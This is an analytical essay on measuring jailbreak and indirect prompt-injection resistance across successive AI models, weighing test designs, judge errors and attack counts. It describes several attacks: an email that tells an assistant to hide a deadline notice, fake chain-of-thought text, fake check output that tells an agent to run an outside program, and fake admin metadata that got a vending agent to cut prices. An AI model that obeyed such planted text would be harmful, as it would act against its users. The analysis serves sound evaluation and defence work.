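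OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the model's safeguards as the company's strongest up to that point and reports that nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on real uses before release. But ordinary use, even by that many partners, is unlikely to reveal a flaw that takes an expert six hours of deliberate attack to find.

GPT-5.6 came with stricter cyber safeguards. OpenAI estimates that those on Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier ones. This estimate measures how much the safeguards block, not how well they resist deliberate attempts to bypass them. AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and the model appeared to keep its ability on public tests of offensive hacking.

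OpenAI claims to have dealt with everything the four private organisations found. For AISI's findings, it says only that it "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks", so it is unclear whether every repair succeeded.

Fixing one jailbreak might barely slow the search for the next. Suppose a system has 20 universal jailbreaks, all equally hard to find, and testers need six hours on average to find one. After the developer fixes it, 19 remain, and the next search takes 6.3 hours on average. The developer would have to fix ten before the average reached 12 hours. A repair that blocks a whole family of attacks slows testers much more, but if each repair is narrow, testers could still find another jailbreak within hours each time, as AISI did.

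OpenAI replies that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that it aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding them. By that standard, the most useful evidence would be how long AISI needed in each successive round of testing, which OpenAI doesn't publish. A rise from four hours to thirty would have been a good reason to continue testing, but if the times had stayed flat, several more weeks of the same routine would probably have achieved little.

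A team that needs a few hours to find each jailbreak could find many in the 36-day testing window, so repairs and retesting probably took up more of the window than finding jailbreaks did. An extra month would mainly have allowed more repairs, and its value depends on how broad those repairs would have been.

### What the clock measures

The published times vary widely with the kind of request and the company.

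| System | Forbidden requests | Time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two unnamed models | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Later model, released six months after it | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| One model, two categories | Biological misuse; other harmful requests | About 5 hours; about 10 minutes |
| Recent models from two companies | Biological misuse | About 30 minutes; about 5 hours |
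| GPT-5.5 | Cyber misuse | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, every round before launch | Cyber misuse | Often within hours |

Davies himself calls the time "a pretty rough metric". Luck is one reason. Suppose that a tester has the same chance of success in every hour of searching. If two models are equally hard to jailbreak, the chance that the later one takes at least $R$ times as long as the earlier one is

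$$\frac{1}{1+R}.$$

Seven hours is 42 times as long as ten minutes, so the chance is 1 in 43, or about 2%. Luck alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, but its size is very uncertain. Under the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 1.1 to over 1,600.

That calculation treats both times as the result of a random search, which isn't quite what happened. The ten-minute result was hardly luck, since anyone who knew the public attack could have used it. Testers need minutes when they already have a working attack and hours when they have to invent one. A developer could therefore raise the time from minutes to hours just by blocking the published attacks. This would still help, because most people who misuse a model will copy an attack and few will invent one. But if somebody published the seven-hour jailbreak, the next attacker would need only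 minutes.

The testers also change. Davies says his team has responded to every advance by defenders with more sophisticated attacks. If testers get twice as good in a year and still need six hours, the safeguards have improved by about the same factor. The times of seven hours in 2025 and six hours for GPT-5.5 therefore wouldn't show that progress had stopped, even if both tests had covered the same category, which they didn't.

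AISI expects that a novice would take much longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. OpenAI and AISI haven't published a time for the same team working without special access to GPT-5.6, so we don't know how much that access shortened the search. The attacks are also secret, so other researchers can't repeat the tests or judge whether two "universal" jailbreaks are equally serious.

One strength of these tests, which most measurements of jailbreaks lack, is that skilled people attacked complete commercial systems and could adapt to the defences they met. For GPT-5.6, the developer also published the unfavourable result in its own system card, so the finding doesn't depend on AISI's account alone. The evidence shows that experts with privileged access could still break leading models in a working day or less, but it is too limited to show how fast safeguards are improving across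 the industry.

### What 700,000 GPU hours of search did

OpenAI also used automated searches to look for universal jailbreaks. For GPT-5.6, these used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip. A thousand A100s running continuously would take about 29 days to do that much computing.

OpenAI used optimisation-based search, which changes an attack a little at a time and keeps the changes that bring it closer to success. It also used reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model by rewarding it when its attacks work, and test-time search, which produces many candidate attacks and compares how well they work against the target.

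After OpenAI changed the safeguards, the best attack went from completing 10.0% of CyberGym tasks to completing none. This drop is less decisive than it looks, because a modest tightening can bring the score on long tasks close to zero while the same jailbreak still works on most single requests. Without blocking, the jailbroken model could complete 83% of the tasks, so before the changes the attack got through all the checks in roughly one solvable task out of eight. In a task with 200 tool calls, that corresponds to about one block per hundred calls. If the changes raised the rate to three per hundred, the attack would complete only about 0.2% of tasks.

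OpenAI does not report how many universal jailbreaks the search found or how the second-best one performed. It also does not show whether the search was still finding better attacks when it stopped, which would be the clearest sign that more computing time would have helped. CyberGym tests only cybersecurity, so the scores do not cover biological requests.

The number of GPU hours, like the 5,000 hours of red teaming for GPT-5, measures effort, not how much the search missed. AISI's results suggest that it missed a good deal, since human experts kept finding universal jailbreaks within hours. The experts may have found kinds of attack that the automated methods rarely produce. Automated search is still useful for routine work because it can run day and night, and OpenAI can repeat it after every change to the safeguards, which would exhaust a human team.

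### No qualifying jailbreak in GPT-6 Astra

Most of the security progress in GPT-5.6 came from the layers around the model. When OpenAI had adaptive attackers test Sol without the production safeguards, Sol resisted them about as well as GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company put more work into the model's own refusals for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol. Part of the evidence comes from a fixed set of attacks on the models without their outer safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber attacks and 98.2% of those in the most severe biology category, compared with 59.0% and 10.3% for Sol. The comparison is biased towards Astra because OpenAI had attacking models write these prompts specifically to break earlier GPT models. More encouragingly, half the prompts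 came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Astra also did better than its predecessors against adaptive attackers quite different from those used in training.

With the safeguards on, old cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations of them no longer produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench. New automated searches did find further jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI changed the safeguards in response. OpenAI says one measured part of this search used 200,000 GPU hours. That figure isn't comparable with the 700,000 GPU hours for GPT-5.6, because it leaves out the computing time used by the attacking models, and because newer attackers such as GPT-Red need less computing time for the same result.

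Four private organisations also attacked Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, an attack had to unblock more forbidden behaviour, and OpenAI then checked how much of its ability the model kept. The organisations may well have found weaker or narrower attacks that didn't count. OpenAI doesn't report how many hours they worked, so readers can't calculate the highest rate of jailbreaks consistent with finding none.

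SecureBio tested whether the safeguarded model refused dangerous biology requests and answered harmless ones. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. Astra still answered about one in six of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, although SecureBio had noted when testing Sol that such answers vary in risk.

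The card's account of jailbreak testing doesn't include a test by AISI, the team that had broken GPT-5.5 and every pre-launch version of GPT-5.6 it was given to attack. If AISI had tried and failed to break Astra with the same access, that would have been much stronger evidence of progress than a clean result from four organisations using different criteria. Astra is probably harder to jailbreak than its predecessors, since OpenAI's own tests consistently point that way, but the outside evidence for this is weaker than the outside evidence that its predecessors could be jailbroken.

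On 22 September OpenAI extended the card to two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Both use the safeguards built for their GPT-5.6 namesakes, and OpenAI describes no outside jailbreak testing of either model. The models' own refusals are stronger than before, at 79.8% for Sol and 87.5% for Luna on the fixed cyber attacks, though OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too.

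## Jailbreak rates measured across successive models

Expert tests like AISI's are hard to compare between models, because the testers, their access and the forbidden requests change from one launch to the next. Running the same attacks on several models removes most of these differences. Researchers who have done this disagree much less than they seem to about whether newer models are harder to jailbreak.

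### Falling rates for GPT, rising rates for Claude

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 forbidden questions in six categories, such as hate and self-harm. They combined each question with 11 published jailbreak methods and tried the resulting 660 attacks on four Llama models and eight GPT models. An attack counted as successful only if the model understood the request and answered it completely. Attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, and the trend was clearest within each family.

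In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) took 198 attacks posted on Discord, Reddit, GitHub and security forums between January and May 2025. They rewrote these in 71 ways, including translations, coded text and emotional appeals, and tried them on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The success rate per attempt rose from 1.3% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to between 3.7% and 4.1% on the Claude 4 models, but fell from 1.9% on a GPT-4 model to 0.6% on GPT-4.5. The OpenAI result agrees with that of JailMeter, which included no Claude models.

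The age of the attacks explains part of the fall in JailMeter. Developers can train new models to resist attacks that were published after older models came out. Huang and colleagues also used two older models, Llama 2 7B and GPT-4o mini, to build their attacks, so the attacks may work better on older models. Age doesn't explain the rise for Claude. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the attack appeared in early 2025, so Claude 4 should have had the advantage.

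The source of the attacks matters more here. Attacks from Discord, which were mostly psychological and made up 43% of the collection, worked on Claude models 3.9% of the time and on OpenAI models 1.6% of the time. Attacks from GitHub, which were mostly technical disguises and made up 18%, worked on Claude models 0.9% of the time and on OpenAI models 1.8% of the time. If Gasmi and colleagues had collected attacks only from GitHub, Claude would have looked like the safer model family.

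Their scoring rule also leaves many replies undecided. They classed 2.0% of all replies as jailbreaks and 44.9% as "neutral", meaning partly compliant or ambiguous. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the neutral share was 59%. If one in twenty of those neutral replies was actually a successful jailbreak, the model's jailbreak rate would be about 7% instead of 4.1%. JailMeter's rule would count a partial answer as a failed jailbreak.

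Some of the numbers in *PrompTrend* also look wrong. Gasmi and colleagues report 199,368 tests, more than they had planned, and attribute the difference to retries. But 199,368 is exactly 312 × 71 × 9, and 312 is the number of attacks they had before removing duplicates. If the duplicates stayed in, widely copied attacks were counted several times. The same test statistic, 892.4, appears for three different comparisons. The rise for Claude would be weak evidence on its own, but a later test of Anthropic models found a similar setback.

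### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, compared three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, on 7,826 forbidden requests. All three faced two kinds of automated attack. In tree search, an attacking model writes several versions of a request, sees the replies and refines the most promising versions. In persuasion, it rewrites the request once, for example by appealing to authority, without seeing any replies. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed that it had worked.

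| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both together | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

With so many requests, chance can't explain these gaps. But Franco switched to a newer attacking model before testing Fable 5.1, which might explain them. If the new attacker were better at everything, both kinds of attack should have gained. Counting only the attempts that drew an answer, tree search's success rate rose modestly, from 9.7% on Fable 5 to 12.1% on Fable 5.1, while persuasion's rose from 0.7% to 9.5%. Running the new attacker on Fable 5 would show whether Fable 5.1 is much easier to persuade or the new attacker is much more persuasive.

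The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is cleaner, since both faced the same attacker. Most of Fable 5's advantage under tree search came from answering less often. It replied to 56% of the attempts, while Opus 4.8 replied to 91%. When the models did reply, the attack worked about equally often (9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8). Declining more often does protect against attacks, but it may also block harmless requests, which a test of only harmful requests can't detect.

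The figure for Fable 5.1 under tree search could be too low. The five judges saw only replies that a first scorer had flagged, and Franco also changed that scorer. The judges confirmed 94% of what the new scorer flagged in tree search, compared with 54% and 60% for the two earlier models. The new scorer was probably stricter, and nobody rechecked the successes it missed.

The ranking also depends on what the attacker wants. Jailbreaks succeeded more often against Opus 4.8 on technical requests such as exploit development, where the rates for both Fable models were close to zero. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, where persuasion worked 45.6% of the time, and Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation. A developer could change the overall order by changing the mix of requests.

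### OpenAI's scores for its own models

Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's fixed cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but this gap probably overstates the improvement because the attackers aimed these prompts at earlier models. Suppose two models are equally hard to jailbreak, and each attack has a 10% chance of working on either one, independently. A tester tries 1,000 attacks on the older model and keeps the 100 that work. Replaying those 100 on both models gives a success rate of close to 100% for the older model and about 10% for the newer one, although the newer one is no safer. The bias in OpenAI's test must be smaller, since Sol resisted most of the cyber prompts, but it also favors the newer model.

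OpenAI's multi-turn test avoids that problem because its attackers respond to the model they face. The attacker gets $n$ attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. On this test, Sol only matched GPT-5.5, and Astra beat both.

The pass rule makes the test very sensitive to errors by the automated grader. If the grader wrongly marks 1% of safe replies as unsafe, a perfectly safe model will pass 50 attempts only about 60% of the time ($0.99^{50}$). OpenAI acknowledges that the grader must be as robust as the model at high budgets, and calls the results for GPT-5.6 "directional rather than definitive".

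More testing doesn't by itself make a model more resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI says it tested the safeguards for GPT-5.6 more intensively than for any earlier release, yet the model itself became no more resistant. Resistance improved only with Astra's new training. The GPT-5.6 testing was still useful, because much of it was aimed at the classifiers around the model. But developers have to use what testing finds to improve the training or the filters.

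### Comparing models of different sizes

Developers often release several sizes of a model at once, and size can affect jailbreak rates more than release date does. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, tested twelve models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each model received 400 harmful requests in plain words, then the same requests inside published jailbreaks.

The jailbreak success rate for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 was 70.8% at 0.5 billion parameters, 51.2% at 7 billion and 12.6% at 72 billion. For Llama it was 65.6% at 1 billion, 53.8% at 3 billion and 17.4% at 70 billion. The two small Llama models are version 3.2 and the large one is version 3.1, so anyone comparing them by version number and ignoring size would conclude that Llama had become far easier to jailbreak.

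Huang and colleagues sometimes saw the opposite pattern, with attacks succeeding less often on smaller models because those models couldn't follow the more complicated prompts. The results may differ because each judge treats confused replies differently. In Pal's tests, 31.1% of the smallest Qwen model's replies were neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer, and the judge counted some of these as successes. When Pal subtracted all such replies, the three Qwen rates became 39.7%, 38.9% and 11.2%. The gap between the two smaller models almost vanished, but the largest was still much harder to jailbreak.

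Size doesn't fully explain the rates either. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini has 3.8 billion parameters and a rate of 25.4%, less than half that of the similar-sized Llama. Pal also compressed the small models and ran them locally, but reached the large ones through hosted services, which may have added filters. Running one model both ways would have shown how much the setup affected the rates.

The twelve models ranked in almost the same order when tested with plain requests, without jailbreaks, but they answered far fewer of them. The largest Qwen model answered 1.8% of the plain requests and 12.6% of the disguised ones, and across all twelve models a jailbreak multiplied the odds of success by 6 to 18. A developer could therefore use plain requests as a simple way to compare models, but not to estimate how often a jailbreak would work.

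### When the judge reverses the order

Every rate so far depends on a judge, and judges can disagree widely about the same replies. Huang and colleagues asked people to label 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, after removing obvious refusals. Their published accuracy figures imply that 73 of these, or 22%, were successful jailbreaks. The other columns below follow from the same figures.

| Judge | Real successes recognised | Failures counted as successes | Success rate it would report |
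|---|---|---|---|
| JailMeter | 95% | 2% | 22% |
| HarmBench, a public benchmark | 81% | 21% | 34% |
| JailbreakRadar, from Chu and colleagues | 99% | 91% | 92% |
| A judge using Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last judge detected no successful jailbreaks, but it agreed with the human labels on 78% of the replies because most of the attempts had failed. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor reason to trust a judge. The table probably makes JailMeter look better than it is, because these replies are harder to classify than ordinary ones and Huang and colleagues wrote the definition of success that their own judge applies. A stronger judge model doesn't necessarily help. When they switched the judge from another benchmark, StrongREJECT, to the more capable GPT-5.1, it no longer detected any successes.

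A judge that makes errors can still rank two models correctly. The reported rate, as before, is $t\alpha+f(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the true rate, $t$ is the share of successes the judge recognises, and $f$ is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. If $t$ and $f$ are the same for both models and $t$ is larger than $f$, the model with the higher true rate will also have the higher reported rate, apart from chance. For the order to reverse, the judge's error rates have to differ between the models.

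This could easily happen when a developer changes how its model refuses. Suppose that an older model has a true rate of 12% and refuses bluntly, so that the judge miscounts only 2% of its failures. A newer model has a true rate of 8%, but tends to open politely and offer some harmless help, and the judge miscounts 15% of its failures. The judge recognises 90% of real successes on both. The reported rates are then

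$$0.90\times 12\%+0.02\times 88\%\approx 12.6\%$$

for the older model and

$$0.90\times 8\%+0.15\times 92\%=21.0\%$$

for the newer one. The newer model is a third less vulnerable but looks far worse.

A tester who knows the error rates can undo this. If $r$ is the reported rate, the true one is

$$\alpha=\frac{r-f}{t-f},$$

which gives back 12% and 8%. The hard part is measuring $f$ for each model. Pal had one person recheck about 80 replies per model, and a sample of that size would put an $f$ of 15% somewhere between about 7% and 23%. The corrected rate for the newer model could then be anything from zero to about 17%. Narrowing the range for $f$ to three points either way would take over 500 labelled replies.

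Something similar may have affected Pal's own ranking. The judge agreed with the human reviewer least on the models with the highest success rates. The smallest Qwen model had the highest rate, but fell to third, behind Google's Gemma 2 and the smallest Llama, after Pal subtracted the confused replies.

Franco's five judges, each from a different company, rated the same replies, and the share they called harmful ranged from 20.0% to 66.5% depending on the judge. Franco argues that the gaps between the three Claude models are still valid because the same five judges rated all three. That holds only if the judges make the same errors on each model, which using the same panel doesn't guarantee.

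False alarms also matter more as models improve. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 1.8% of Pal's plain requests, but a judge that wrongly counted 1.8% of failed attempts as successes would report the same rate for a model that never complied. Many of the rates in *PrompTrend* are nearly as low.

### Filters and persistent attackers

Most of these tests leave out at least some of the safeguards that users meet. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected replies to jailbreaks from several models, most of them older, and checked how many attacks would have passed a filter on both the request and the answer. On Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, a tree-search attack succeeded on 98% of requests. Only 28% of these attacks would have passed OpenAI's moderation filter, and 8% would have passed Llama Guard. At least one filter could detect nearly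 every kind of attack they tried.

A newer model can therefore be harder to misuse without being more robust than the last one, if the developer has put a better filter around it. A more robust model can also be easier to misuse if it is open-weight and someone runs it without a filter. But Xin and colleagues used attacks designed to beat only the models. A determined attacker who knew about Llama Guard would try to get past it too, so 8% is too low an estimate for that case.

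Static attacks can make a model look almost immune. Franco tried six fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play, on all 7,826 requests. They worked in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8, compared with 8.5% for tree search. Much of this fiftyfold difference comes from how attempts were counted, because one tree-search attempt can include about two dozen prompts, while each disguise counted as a separate attempt. Counted by request, the fixed disguises worked on at most 1.0% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of those to Fable 5. Tree search still succeeded at least eight times as often on Opus 4.8 and more than 20 times as often on Fable 5.

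Most successful attacks needed only one or two rounds of revision. Open-weight models also do badly against repeated attempts. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) reports that attacks spread over several messages worked at least a quarter of the time on every open-weight model it covers.

### Attacks that nobody has invented yet

A developer can lower the success rate of known attacks without making its model better at resisting new ones. Suppose 90% of the attacks in a test are old and 10% are new, and all of them work 40% of the time on last year's model. The developer trains this year's model on the old attacks, and their success rate falls to 2%, while the new ones still work 40% of the time. The overall rate drops from 40% to 5.8%, even though new attacks are as likely to succeed as before.

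Developers do train and test this way, and they should, because it makes old attacks less useful to anyone who copies them. It also means one would expect rates on published attacks to fall, as they do in JailMeter, even if resistance to new attacks hadn't changed.

Attacks kept out of training are more informative than attacks used in it. Astra did well against the attackers that OpenAI held back from its training, which suggests that some of its resistance carries over to unfamiliar attacks. It is unclear how much carries over, because OpenAI built all of these attackers itself, and an outsider may think of an attack that none of them would try.

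Franco's tree search wrote new prompts for each model, so the models couldn't have learned them in advance, although the search method was well known. In that test, resistance improved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 and then apparently got worse. A stronger design would collect attacks that people invent after the newer model's release and run them on both models, using the same judge and enough human labels to correct the judge's errors on each model. Until someone runs such tests regularly, a falling jailbreak rate is good evidence that copied attacks will fail more often on a new model, but weak evidence about how long it will withstand people who invent new attacks.

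## Prompt injection rates in models that use tools

Testing for indirect prompt injection requires an agent, a model that can use tools such as a search engine, an email account or a command line. The tester counts how often planted text diverts the agent from its task. These rates vary even more between tests than jailbreak rates do, partly because a rate can look tiny for one attempt but not for fifteen.

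### From a planted email to an unwanted action

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an email assistant to check for urgent messages. The model writes a call to the inbox tool, and the software around the model runs the call and adds the result to the model's input. One of the emails is a real notice about a contract deadline. Another looks like marketing but contains instructions to mark the deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary. The model processes the system prompt, the user's request and the emails as one text, then writes what comes next. If the attack works, it writes a call that marks the notice as read, followed by a normal-looking summary of the other mail. The user sees only the summary and misses the deadline.

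Every tool in this example worked as its programmers intended, and the assistant had permission to mark emails as read. The failure happened when the model treated a stranger's text as a request from its user.

Developers try to prevent this by labelling text with its source and training the model to rank the sources. The system prompt ranks highest, followed by the developer's and the user's messages, then tool results. OpenAI calls this the instruction hierarchy. But the model's tendency to follow this ranking is learned, much like its tendency to refuse, and unusual text can overcome it. In an attack called fake chain of thought, the planted text imitates the notes a model writes to itself while it works. The model may then carry on as if it had already decided to do what the attacker wants. Of the 27 strategies Dziemian and colleagues compared, this one succeeded most often, in 4.3% of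 attempts.

Training a model to ignore every instruction in a document wouldn't work, because users often want it to follow some of them. A programmer may ask a coding agent to follow a project's setup guide, and an error message that recommends changing a setting is often right. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this. The planted text looked like the output of a failed check and included an instruction to change a script so that it would download and run an outside program. GPT-5.5 made the change, while GPT-5.6 ignored the instruction and ran the checks another way. A model has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's request, and an attacker can try to make a harmful one look as though it does.

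### How a launch widens the exposure

A new model can resist prompt injection better than its predecessor and still be hijacked more often, because it usually has more tools. Suppose an assistant reads 10 pieces of outside text a day, and a planted instruction works 2% of the time. Its successor cuts that rate to 0.5%, but it also has connectors to the user's accounts in other services and reads 100 pieces a day. If the same share of the texts contains planted instructions, there will be 2.5 times as many successful attacks per user.

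New permissions also increase the damage a successful injection can do. Anthropic points out that a browser agent can open pages, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, and that an attacker who gains influence over the agent can exploit all of these actions.

Exposure to prompt injection can grow without a new model. On 29 September 2026, almost four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended the system card to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An agent that runs all day will probably read more outside text than a chat assistant, often with nobody watching, so the same failure rate per attack could lead to many more hijacks.

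### OpenAI's scores on known attacks

The GPT-5.6 card gives the share of injection attacks that successive OpenAI models resisted in two tests. The first test places attacks in connector output. The second places stronger attacks in search results and in the output of functions, which are outside programs that a developer lets the model call.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
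|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | 0.649 | 0.971 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Search and function-calling | 0.423 | 0.568 | 0.697 | no value | 0.910 |

The improvement is large, but OpenAI describes the attacks in these tests as known, so the scores have the same weakness as jailbreak rates on published prompts. Later tests with new attacks showed that GPT-5.5 was still vulnerable to injection, despite its perfect score on connectors.

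Sol's 0.910 on the harder test also looks better than it is. If an attacker makes ten independent tries and each has a 9% chance, the chance that at least one works is

$$1-0.910^{10}\approx 61\%.$$

Real tries are unlikely to be independent. If 9% of the attacks always worked on Sol and the rest never did, its score would still be 0.910, but repeating a failed attack would never work. Trying ten different attacks would help more, though attacks that rely on the same trick tend to fail together. An attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more than 61% of the time.

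In a Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, strong prompt injections worked 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Assuming that attempts are independent would give about 38% within ten, which is fairly close to the measured rate, and about 99% within 100, which is far too high.

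OpenAI dropped both tests from the Astra card because recent models had saturated them, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to tell the models apart. That was clearly true of the connectors test. Sol's score on the other test was still some way below the maximum, but OpenAI published no score for Astra.

### An attacker trained by self-play

OpenAI replaced these tests with GPT-Red, a model that it trained to attack other models. In each round of training, GPT-Red receives a defending model's task and one place where it may plant text, such as a single search result or a few unimportant files. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the response. Automated checks reject the final version if it breaks the rules, for example by altering something that a real attacker couldn't reach. Both models learn from rewards, which GPT-Red earns if the attack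 achieves its goal and the defender earns for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.

This self-play keeps making the problem harder for each side. Once the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red gets no reward for it and has to find another. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against many. They started from GPT-5.5, with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a production model.

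OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares GPT-Red with human attackers on scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. GPT-Red found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The people may have been at a disadvantage because GPT-5.1 joined the competition only for its second main round. Wallace and colleagues note that people may come up with types of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't.

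GPT-Red also attacked Vendy, an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it sets prices, orders stock and talks to customers over Slack. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent. It got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The attack on the real agent used fake metadata to make the message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

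OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, and earlier models on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors. This greatly improved resistance to familiar types of attack. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of direct fake chain-of-thought attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. When Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on groups of indirect attacks and scenarios kept out of training, it resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the group. Some groups were difficult by design, because the researchers had trained the model on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half.

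Direct injection, where the attacker is the user, is now much less of a problem for these models than indirect injection. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks on Sol worked, compared with 3.77% of its indirect attacks. The indirect rate was 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the smallest of the three, though Luna had been the weakest on the search and function-calling test.

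OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, a failure rate of 0.21% compared with Sol's 3.77%. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13%, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If OpenAI used the same test, injections succeed against GPT-6 Sol about 14 times as often as against Astra, so customers who choose the cheaper model can't rely on Astra's figure.

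OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red and then tests them with it, so all these numbers can miss weaknesses that other tests would reveal. In a different test in the Astra card, OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and a simulated message board that contained instructions to misbehave, such as by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions 52% of the time, although it had failed on fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks. Astra never followed them. OpenAI had revised this test repeatedly to provoke bad behaviour, so 52% isn't a typical rate.

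### What 272,000 attempts found

Public competitions bring in attackers whom the developer didn't train or choose. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an early one, which Gray Swan held online. The competition covered several kinds of misuse, including attacks by the user, such as talking a medical assistant into revealing another patient's records.

Dziemian and colleagues report on a later competition on indirect injection, run by Gray Swan with support from the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several AI developers. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer didn't reveal this.

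Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5%. People still successfully attacked Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. The secrecy rule lowered the rates. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those attacks met the other conditions. For Opus 4.5, the published figures imply harmful actions in about 2% of attempts, four times its official rate.

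All participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They didn't test multi-turn attacks, and most of the models ran without the step-by-step reasoning that users can often switch on.

The number of successes on each model rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. The competition had no repair stage and participants could reuse whatever worked, unlike in Goel and Okumoto's model of software testing, where failures become rarer as testers find flaws and programmers remove them. One template, telling the model that it's inside a simulation, appeared in 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. A fourth week would almost certainly have produced more successes, but perhaps few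 new kinds of attack.

Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A developer with only a few days for testing would therefore do well to start with attacks that have worked on the most resistant existing models.

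Replaying attacks also shows why the success rate per attempt can badly understate the danger. On the Claude and GPT models, attacks that had worked once worked again at least half the time. An attacker with access to the same model can fail hundreds of times in private, as GPT-Red could in its simulation of Vendy, and send the victim only the version that worked. That version's chance of success is much closer to one in two than to Opus 4.5's one in 200, though it would be somewhat lower in practice because the victim's inbox won't match the one the attacker practised on.

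Gray Swan has since repeated the competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five further rounds up to August 2026, as well as a public contest with large prizes for attacks on agents in the form that companies deploy. In December, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes a self-funded indirect-injection benchmark. Repeated rounds can supply the new attacks needed to compare successive models fairly.

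### One attempt and fifteen attempts

Anthropic and OpenAI have both used attacks from these competitions in their system cards. Anthropic's benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to TechFeed, and replaced an older Gray Swan benchmark that Claude models had nearly saturated. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives the results from the system card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026.

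| Model | Chance that an attack works within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

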